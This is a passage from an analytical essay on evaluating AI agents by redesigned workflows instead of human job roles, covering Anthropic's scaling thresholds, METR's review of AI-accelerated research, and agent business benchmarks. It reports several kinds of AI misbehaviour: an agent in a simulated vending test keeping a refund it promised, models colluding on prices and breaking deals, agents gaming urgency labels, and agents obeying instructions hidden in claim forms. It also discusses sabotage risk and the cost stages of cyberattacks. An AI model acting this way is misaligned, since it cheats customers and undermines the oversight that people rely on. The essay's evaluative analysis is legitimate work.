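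The evidence so far partly supports each side. Current agents fail at real tasks that any workflow would require of them, which supports Patel. Firms with identical tools get very different results, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The speed-up at Anthropic isn't clear evidence for either side, because the company has the most capable models, does mostly software work and has also changed how it works.

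### When a role score should predict well

A score on human tasks should be a good guide when the employer plans to use the agent much as the tester did. Suppose the insurer plans to keep its current claims process for another year. It tests an agent on a random sample of its recent claims, using the clerk's screens and files that are as incomplete as usual. It measures success at the error rate it can tolerate and counts the time people spend checking. If the supervisor can keep up with the extra recommendations, the agent should save about as much time in the office as it did in the test.

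The forecast becomes less accurate if any of this changes. A score on tidy claims will be too high for an office where customers forget their receipts, and a score for the old process may be far too low once the insurer lets agents run several steps together. Even an accurate forecast of the minutes saved isn't enough to predict how many clerks the insurer will need, because quicker payments may encourage customers to claim for smaller losses. Similarly, a researcher at Epoch AI who tried AI on tasks from their own job counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use, but still warned that the findings didn't mean they expected to lose their job by early 2029.

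## Do role-based evaluations misjudge risk?

A safety evaluator who misreads a role-based score may leave a dangerous model with too little protection, which is a more serious mistake than an insurer employing too many or too few clerks. In 2025, Anthropic treated a model's ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher as a sign of danger. It has since moved to a threshold based on how fast its models are improving. The evidence suggests that the earlier test would have signaled the danger late, because progress at the company seems to have roughly doubled while its models still needed people for the most important research.

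### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one if it could achieve in one year as much progress as two years would bring at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024.

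Anthropic measured that pace in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. More computing power contributed a factor of 4.2, more efficient algorithms 2.8, and improvements made after the main training roughly 3 (4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35). Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean an increase of 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

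At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to protect the model against thieves not backed by a government and explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Its main worry at this level was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. The researcher's job presumably served as a proxy for access, since an AI doing that job writes code and runs experiments that other people rely on.

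Both thresholds are hard to test for directly, so Anthropic allowed itself to rule them out by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It therefore used one set of tasks as a proxy for both a whole job and the pace of a whole field. If a model could do the tasks, this method could no longer rule out either threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the junior-researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The last row of the table is the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose threshold Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

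| Version | Date | The warning sign for AI autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | AI that can replicate and adapt on its own |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI that can do a junior researcher's whole job and, as a second threshold, AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
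| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, with a note that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress that is, or that Anthropic expects to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, plausibly because of AI |

The April clarification matters because researchers could become twice as productive without models improving twice as fast. Research also needs computing power, and a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

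The rewrite also separated two dangers, high-stakes sabotage and automated research, that the threshold based on a junior researcher's job had combined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, sabotage now has its own threshold, at which Anthropic will describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, the company promises to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do.

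### Acceleration before replacement

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still measured autonomy against an existing human job. Models had reached the top scores on most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic contacted five employees who had initially chosen a different answer and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.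 One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

A better survey could fix those faults, but METR also had an objection that applies to any test of whether AI can replace a worker. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only set the direction of the research, progress could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing anyone.

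Suppose a researcher spends eight hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to try and 32 hours trying it. If AI takes over the 32 hours and its work needs no checking, the researcher can direct five times as much research. An evaluator who asked whether AI could do the whole job would still answer no.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It recommended that Anthropic also track company-wide measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

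### Testing a whole company

In an evaluation of that kind, METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The evaluation therefore covered the company as it normally works and compared its pace with its earlier pace.

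The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so public releases alone would have shown a smaller change.

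Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. With the estimate of 1.9, that would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

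Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. A role-based evaluation would probably miss this gain, because the extra experiments weren't part of anyone's job before.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. So the company had apparently sped up a lot before AI could work alone on those parts, much as METR had warned in May. The case is an imperfect test of that warning because nobody has published whether Anthropic's unreleased models could do a junior researcher's whole job.

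### From a faster researcher to a faster company

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows with a rough calculation that it need not contradict a twofold speedup for the company as a whole.

AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If s is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, and k is how many times faster researchers now improve them, then:

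overall pace = s × k + (1 − s)

Anthropic's growth figures from 2025 imply that algorithms' share of progress, s, is about 0.6, if post-training improvements count as algorithmic. To double the overall pace, researchers would then have to improve algorithms about 2.7 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, k is the square root of the increase in labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of about seven (2.7²). Cotra's range is four to nine. She raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, so each new one takes more work. Under the same assumptions, but without that adjustment, the uplift of about 2.8 that Kwa's simplest formula gives for Anthropic's code output would raise the overall pace by only about 40%.

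The answer depends heavily on how much computing power matters. If labour had twice the weight of computing power, a speed-up of about 4.4 would double the pace. The formula also shows how a role score could overstate this kind of risk. If labour and computing power were equally important, the company's pace would rise by a factor of only about 1.7 even if every colleague matched the researcher who can direct five times as much research. If most experiments were already waiting for computers, a company could replace all its junior researchers and hardly speed up.

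### What a company-wide assessment depends on

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Outsiders need a company's cooperation to study the whole company, whereas they can run a benchmark on a public model without the developer's permission.

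Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring. In August it said AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet doubling the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", although its best task-based tests had already reached their limits, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

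Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the factor had passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but suggested that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

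In early November, Anthropic told investors in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

A threshold based on pace measures the danger more directly than one based on a job, but it is harder to apply. Evaluators have to choose an earlier period for comparison and decide how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the months METR used for comparison. If so, its progress could have doubled by METR's measure without reaching the policy's threshold, which is twice its fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. A new trend also takes several models to show up, so a company that waited for observed progress might get its warning months late. Counting expected progress avoids the delay but gives more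 weight to the company's own forecasts.

### How reorganising work changes the danger

In the claims office, a role-based evaluation would measure how often an agent in the clerk's job makes a wrong payment. Suppose the clerk and the agent both get one claim in a hundred wrong. At 20 minutes per claim, the clerk settles 24 claims in an eight-hour day and makes about one wrong payment every four days. After a hurricane, the insurer might run 50 copies of the agent at two minutes per claim. Together they would settle 1,500 claims and make 15 wrong payments an hour. The error rate is the same, but the insurer could lose far more money before anyone notices a problem.

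Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a share p of fraudulent claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the clerk and the supervisor each miss 10% of fraudulent claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 1% of fraudulent claims get past both. If the insurer gives both jobs to copies of one model and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 5.5% get through. If the copies always miss the same claims, 10% get through, because the second review catches nothing the first missed. Testing each reviewer alone would give a detection rate of 90% in all three cases.

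Separate human jobs also provide separate approvals. A dishonest clerk has to deceive or recruit at least one other person to get a payment out. If the insurer merges recommending, approving and paying into one AI chain and checks only a sample of claims afterwards, a single agent can cause an improper payment. The agent might make a mistake, or it might follow instructions that a customer hid in the claim form.

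Firms have an economic incentive to remove such checks from AI chains, because much of a chain's saving comes from skipping them. Demirer and colleagues' model leaves out the cost of undetected errors, so a manager who used it to design the office would remove too many checks.

Reorganisation can also make the work safer. A clerk's login might give access to the customer's policy, past claims and bank details, because one person needs all of them. An agent that only checks for power failures needs an address, a date and the weather records. If a customer tricks that agent, it can't reveal bank details or make payments. An evaluator who gave one agent the clerk's whole job and permissions might find dangers that wouldn't exist in the reorganised workflow.

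Some danger remains even with narrow permissions, because agents pass information to one another. A fraud-checking agent that can't send money can still write a false summary that leads someone else to send it. In Allianz's Project Nemo, the person who decides on payouts is a safeguard only if they have the time and information to disagree with the agents.

Dividing work among agents can also weaken the checking. In human groups, each member may leave a problem to the others, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, and a team of agents might do the same. If the fraud-checking agent notices that an address looks wrong, it may still pass the claim on because another agent checks the cover. An evaluator who tested each agent alone would miss this.

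A human role normally makes clear who has to deal with such a problem. A firm that splits up a clerk's job may therefore have to assign the clerk's responsibilities as deliberately as the tasks.

Giving each claims handler a separate agent could cause trouble too, because the handlers share the supervisor's time. Each agent might mark its claims as urgent to get the supervisor's attention first, until the label no longer showed which claims were urgent. The agents could all do well in individual tests and still slow down the office.

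### Which stage of an attack gets cheaper

People who misuse AI have even less reason than companies to keep existing jobs as they are. An evaluator of cyberattack risk could ask whether an agent performs as well as a professional security tester. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, instead proposes following an attack from beginning to end and asking which resource-intensive stages AI could make easier.

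The following costs are invented, and the stages are deliberately broad.

| Stage | Cost without AI | Cost with model A | Cost with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Getting in | $70,000 | $70,000 | $35,000 |
| Using the access | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Whole attack | $100,000 | $70,000 | $65,000 |

Model A fully automates two of the three stages and would do much better in a test that gave each stage equal weight. Model B automates none of them but makes the whole attack cheaper, because it halves the cost of the most expensive stage. The ranking could change if a later model made it possible to get in for $5,000, because preparation would then be the largest expense and model A's skills would matter more.

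A criminal can also change the process to suit an unreliable agent by making many more attempts. Suppose an attempt led by an expert costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in five, while an attempt by an agent costs $100 and succeeds one time in 500. Each attempt by the agent is 100 times less likely to succeed, but the average cost of a success falls from $100,000 to $50,000. This assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that nobody reacts to the hundreds of failures. Defenders may notice repeated attempts and block them, so an evaluator has to include the chance of detection.

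For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly compared what people with a basic scientific education could achieve with full access to a model and with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. This is the right comparison for that danger because a model that helps people with whatever was stopping them can be dangerous even if it can't replace an expert.

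The cost of an attack is harder to estimate than the score on a task, since criminals don't publish what they spend and costs differ between defenders. Real incidents can supply some of this information, and METR has briefly investigated how agents behaved and worked together in a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Tests of single tasks are still useful, because an evaluator has to know whether a model can do a stage of an attack before estimating how much it would save.

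## What would a test of a redesigned workflow have to measure?

A test of a redesigned workflow specifies what the process must deliver but not how. For the claims office, an evaluator would measure how many claims were settled correctly and at what cost, regardless of which person or agent did each step. The evaluator would also have to decide who may redesign the office, how much they may spend, and how to separate the effect of a better process from that of a better model. No published test seems to cover all of this, but several cover parts of it.

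### The product, the designers and the budget

The evaluator first defines an accepted result. A settled insurance claim might count if the payment matches what a panel of experienced handlers would pay, the customer hears within three days, and an auditor could follow the file. The definition has to include everything the insurer cares about, because designers will neglect whatever it leaves out. In a simulated vending business scored only on the final bank balance, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

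The evaluator also has to say in advance what the designers may change and what stays fixed. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, calls this the *declared boundary*, which also covers who may make changes, how long the comparison lasts and how to judge the outcome. The insurer might let designers merge steps and move the human check, but not change the policy's terms. If they change the standard for a correct payment, the evaluator should report results under the old and new standards separately.

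The designers could be claims experts, agents or both. Experts know unwritten rules and exceptions. Drawing on their own projects, Bandara, Gore and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) that understanding the work well enough to decide what to delegate is now a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Agents can produce many more designs for the same money, but those designs may stay close to the existing jobs.

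Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, used a language model to redesign 10,000 British civil service roles based on their job adverts. The model had to remove tasks that AI could do, replace each with a new one, and fill any spare time. It changed 96% of the roles but replaced only 12% of the tasks. Two-thirds of the replacements explicitly involved checking AI output. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance, which includes such checking, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. The model filled most of the spare time with routine reporting and monitoring.

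These results depend heavily on the instructions. The model had to replace every task it removed, so no role could disappear, and it had no target for what the department should produce. When the extra work had to be something AI couldn't already do well, tasks involving direct contact with people rose from about 23% to 44% of it.

The model proposed larger changes when it could move work between roles. Ledingham and colleagues asked it to remove one post from each of 80 teams, or 6.4% of all posts. The model merged roles in 66 of the teams, and the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7%. Junior posts fell by 13.6%, while senior posts rose slightly. These are proposals, and nobody has tested whether the redesigned teams could do the work.

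The study also suggests that job titles are a poor basis for a test. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0% of the variation in how much of the work AI could do, while 65.3% was between tasks within the same role.

The old process should get the same budget for improvements as the agent-based one, whoever does the redesigning. If specialists spend a month rebuilding the office around agents and nobody has touched the clerk's process for years, AI will get credit for improvements that didn't need it. Ford's accounts department, for example, got rid of invoices with an ordinary database. A third version of the office, redesigned for the same money without agents, would show how much of the gain requires AI.

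### What to record

Wu and colleagues propose that organisations keep a *workflow record* covering the old process and its aim, the agents' authority, the points of human review, serious errors, unapproved actions by agents, and all human effort, including repairs. An evaluator could turn this record into measurements for the claims office as follows.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Full cost per accepted result | Add the costs of AI, staff, repairs and the redesign itself, and divide by the number of accepted claims |
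| Human checking time | Log the minutes people spend reading, correcting and redoing agents' work |
| Errors that agents share | Insert claims with known faults and have each reviewer record a judgement before seeing the others' |
| Delay at hand-offs | Record when one person or agent finishes with a claim and when the next one starts |
| Severity of failures | Record the money lost, the harm to the customer and the time before anyone noticed |
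| Recovery without AI | Switch the agents off for a day and count the claims that staff can still settle |
| Control and responsibility | Ask staff to stop a wrong payment and to find out who authorised it |

The full cost can depend heavily on how long the design lasts. In an invented example, a redesign costs $60,000. For every 1,000 claims, the office then spends $500 on AI, $2,000 on checking and $1,200 on repairs, and 980 claims meet the standard. If the design lasts for 20,000 claims, the redesign adds $3,000 per 1,000 claims, and each accepted claim costs about $6.84. A clerk at $30 an hour who takes 20 minutes per claim, with the same share accepted, would cost $10.20 per accepted claim. But if a new model makes the design obsolete after 5,000 claims, the redesign's cost per accepted claim rises to about $16.

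Shared errors are harder to measure than costs, because reviewers who agree may all be wrong. Wang simulated an office where one agent proposes a decision and three others review it. Each agent is right 90% of the time by itself, and in 10% of cases a common source of error gives all four the same judgement. When the reviewers never copy the proposal, the majority decision is wrong 3.5% of the time and all four agents agree on 69% of cases. When each reviewer has an 80% chance of copying it, the error rate rises to 9.6% and agreement rises to 91%. A manager who saw only the final votes might therefore think the office was more reliable when reviewers copied the proposal.

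Hiding the proposal until the reviewers have committed to their own judgements brings the error rate back to 3.5%. It doesn't prevent errors with a common cause, such as a fault in the model they all use. Wang shows that with two agents, copying and common causes can produce exactly the same voting record. The evaluator therefore needs the private judgements as well as the final votes.

Whether agents make the same errors also affects where a person is most useful. In one set of Wang's simulations, people were wrong 20% of the time and agents 10%. When the agents' errors were unrelated, the most accurate arrangement within the budget was one agent checked by six other agents. When the agents always made the same errors, it was a person checked by one agent, with a second person settling disagreements. The simulations can't show how often real agents share errors, so an evaluator should measure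 this before deciding where to put the human check.

Human control depends on people as well as the workflow's design. Wu and colleagues say that reviewers need the skill, time, information and authority to overrule an agent, and must be able to continue the work when the system is down. These abilities can fade, because junior staff often learn to recognise mistakes by doing the routine work that is easiest to delegate. An insurer that passes the outage test in the first month should repeat it a year later, when some experienced clerks may have left.

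Evaluators should also record an agent's recommendation separately from the final decision. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed it and carried it out. An evaluator who recorded only the dismissal would overstate the agent's autonomy and miss the people responsible.

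### How much evidence delegation needs

Checking results may be the largest human task left in a redesigned process, so designers will want to let some results through unchecked. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) calculates how many results experts must evaluate before that can happen. In its setup, one model answers a question and a second scores the answer and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. An answer that scores high enough goes out unchecked, and a person handles the rest.

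The organisation first sets the highest error rate it will accept among unchecked answers. Experts then judge a sample of the answers that would have gone out unchecked. A scoring rule passes only if the sample contains so few errors that a true error rate at the limit would be unlikely.

Suppose the insurer accepts errors in up to 5% of unchecked claims and wants to be 90% confident that the true rate is no higher. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n claims would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 10% at 45 claims. So 45 correct claims in a row would be enough to test one rule chosen in advance. The insurer needs many more if it finds some errors or has to choose among several rules.

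Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using the benchmark's corrected answers in place of live experts. With the same 5% limit and 90% confidence, the AI released an average of only 2.5% of its answers unchecked after 1,000 evaluations, because in 27 of 30 repetitions the evidence wasn't strong enough to approve any rule. After 5,000 evaluations, it released 24.2%. The models were the same in both cases, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

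Relying on the second model's scores alone didn't work. When Cho and Sun released answers after several high scores in a row, the AI handled 77–87% of the questions, but 5.7–8.2% of those answers were wrong. Requiring several perfect scores in a row kept errors below the limit but released at most 1.3% of the answers.

The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the AI's true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. In a simulation, 600 evaluations were enough for a gap of five percentage points, but a gap of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth in general. A slightly more accurate model can therefore save a lot of expert time before the office opens.

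For the claims office, 5,000 evaluations at four minutes each would take 333 hours. If agents could then settle 24% of 10,000 claims a year unchecked, and each would have taken a clerk 20 minutes, the insurer would save 800 hours a year. It would make up the hours spent on evaluation in about five months, provided it didn't replace the model first, because the statistical guarantee holds only while the models and the procedure stay the same.

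The guarantee also treats all errors alike. An insurer might tolerate a 5% error rate on $50 payments but not on $5,000 ones, so it would need to set a separate limit for large claims. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend delegating more where people can easily spot and reverse mistakes before they do serious harm.

### Separating the model from the workflow

An insurer that introduces a new model and a new workflow together can't tell how much each contributed. Wang proposes a *factorial design*, which tests the changes separately and together, using the same kinds of cases and the same standard of success. The following invented example shows the hours of work per accepted case.

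| | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 9 |
| New model | 8 | 3 |

The new model alone saves two hours and the new workflow alone saves one, so together one might expect them to save three. They actually save seven, and the other four come from the combination:

combination effect = (10 − 3) − (10 − 8) − (10 − 9) = 4

The new model would save two hours in a test of the old workflow, but six hours (9 − 3) at a firm that had already redesigned its work. Because the saving depends on the workflow, an evaluator has to say which workflow a reported figure refers to.

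Wang uses the example of a team that can draft four pieces of work a day, review five and integrate nine to explain how such an effect can arise. The slowest stage, drafting, limits output to four. Doubling the drafting capacity raises output only to five, because reviewing becomes the limit. Raising only the reviewing capacity, to eight, leaves output at four. Doing both raises output to eight, and three of the four extra pieces come from the combination (8 − 5 − 4 + 4 = 3).

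A small change in procedure can also alter how models compare. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 28.1% of the problems on the first attempt. When a simulated user gave feedback and let them try again, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1% and Gemini 37.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 21.9% to 40.6%, overtaking Gemini. All these scores are multiples of 1/32, so they probably rest on 32 problems, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini after feedback would then be only five problems.

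A combination effect takes more data to measure than a simple comparison because it depends on four averages. If the hours per case have a standard deviation of four, a test with 64 cases in each of the four groups would measure the effect to within about two hours. That is enough to distinguish a four-hour effect from zero, but the test needs 256 cases and covers only one redesign.

The results also go out of date. Wang simulated an office that repeatedly chose among three workflows after checking a sample of their results. In a stable environment, the office chose better if it kept all its past evidence. But when one of the worse workflows suddenly became the best halfway through, the old evidence made the office slow to switch. In the last eight rounds, the net value per task was 0.48 if the office kept all its evidence and 0.72 if it kept only evidence from the current round and the previous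 eight. An insurer could make the same mistake if it relied on last year's comparison after a much better model had come out.

### Simulated companies and real shops

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on it, the agent has to use the company's project-management, coding, file and chat systems, and language models play its colleagues. This setup restores some of the organisational difficulty that most benchmarks remove, but the evaluator still chooses the tasks. Agents get partial credit at set checkpoints. If a checkpoint rewards a step that a better process would skip, an agent that skips it could lose partial credit.

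*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) makes such environments easier to reproduce. Its software generates a fictional company from a few settings and a *seed*, a number that makes the result repeatable. It gives the company matching customer records, messages and databases, and calculates the correct answer to each test question from those records. On the benchmark's own scorecard, the average realism score of 23 generated companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0. But realistic records don't show whether employees would behave realistically when an agent changed their jobs.

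Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test that gives the agent more freedom in how it reaches its goal. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and its score is the money it has at the end. The agent starts with $500, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached $8,017. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 5's average is about 18% of that estimate, which is not based on people playing the game.

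The result also depends on the competitors in the market. In a version where models competed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. A test that scored only profit would reward successful price-fixing.

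Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better records of costs and customers, and a web browser. It also added two agents, one to act as chief executive and one to make branded merchandise. After these changes, weeks with losses largely disappeared.

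Because these changes all happened in the same period, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The merchandise agent also seemed to help, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. The chief executive agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

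Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Running the old model with the new procedures, and the new model with the old ones, would have shown more about what improved the shop. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad decisions, and a full account of the costs would include that work.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows why the cost of AI belongs in that account. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires staff and orders supplies, while people serve the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first month and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still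 can't turn a profit*, reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Mona. New cafés often struggle, and Andon Labs doesn't seem to have opened a similar one with a human manager and the same budget. Luna's shop in San Francisco is hard to judge for the same reason. A reporter found it without customers and losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), but a human-run shop with the same stock might have done no better.

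### When a team of agents beats one

Designers who can design the workflow freely will have to decide how many agents to use. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a single-agent system as one where one model controls everything in a continuous loop, even if it uses tools or reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has several agents that send each other messages.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) summarises a study of 260 combinations of models, benchmarks and team structures. Teams tended to help when a single agent's accuracy was below about 45% and to hurt when it was higher. If this also holds for insurance claims, a better model could turn a useful team into a waste of money, so the insurer would need to repeat the comparison after each upgrade. But none of the benchmarks in that study included a user working with the agents.

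The comparison also depends on whether the team and the single agent get the same budget. Suppose the single agent succeeds 40% of the time and a team that costs four times as much succeeds 70% of the time. For the cost of one team attempt, the single agent could try four times. If its attempts were independent and the office could recognise a good result, it would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). If nobody could tell which attempt was right, the team might still be the better choice.

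A single agent can also do some of a team's specialised work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of *skills*, or instructions for particular kinds of work, could perform almost as well as a team of agents, with far less computation and delay. The agent became worse at choosing the right skill once the library grew too large, especially if skills were similar. An insurer might therefore replace several agents with one, but keep its instructions for food-spoilage and flood claims clearly distinct.

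Teams of agents can do well when a problem divides cleanly. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a team split programming problems into smaller goals and shared its progress. Giving one team more computation was better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, continuing was better than starting again only up to about 22 calls.

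On other problems, extra agents can lower accuracy. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that once a team grew beyond its best size, accuracy fell sharply on reasoning questions but less on questions that mainly required knowledge. Small models did worse in teams of any size. These tests used older models, so the best team sizes are probably out of date.

### Design choices, cost and repeatability

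A workflow has too many possible designs to test them all. An evaluator can instead give several independent groups the same budget to redesign the workflow, then report the range of their results. The best result shows what at least one group could achieve, though a larger budget might lead to a better one.

Picking the highest-scoring of many designs also exaggerates how good that design is. Suppose 20 designs each settle 80% of claims correctly, and the evaluator tries each on 100 claims. The highest score will typically be about 87% by luck alone. The evaluator can avoid this by letting designers practise on one set of claims and scoring the winning design on another.

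A design may also work only with the model and scaffold its designers used. The evaluator can check this by running the design with a second model, first as it is and then after giving the designers a small budget to adapt it. If a few days' work restores the performance, the insurer can switch models cheaply. If it takes another complete redesign, the insurer should spread the cost of the first redesign over a shorter period.

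Simulated colleagues and customers make tests cheaper, but they may be more patient, honest or predictable than real ones. Slashdot reports that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded one vending-machine agent to give away its entire stock, something a simulated customer might never have tried. An evaluator could run most cases with simulated people and a smaller sample with real staff and customers. If the same workflow designs perform best in both, the simulated results are more credible.

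Even simulations can be expensive. According to TechFeed, one Vending-Bench run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testing 20 designs with two models, five times each, would take 200 runs and at least 12 billion tokens. An insurer could reduce the cost by first testing designs on old claims, for which it already knows the correct payments, and rejecting the poor ones. The remaining designs would still need a live trial, because old claims can't show how long customers would wait or how staff would cope with an outage.

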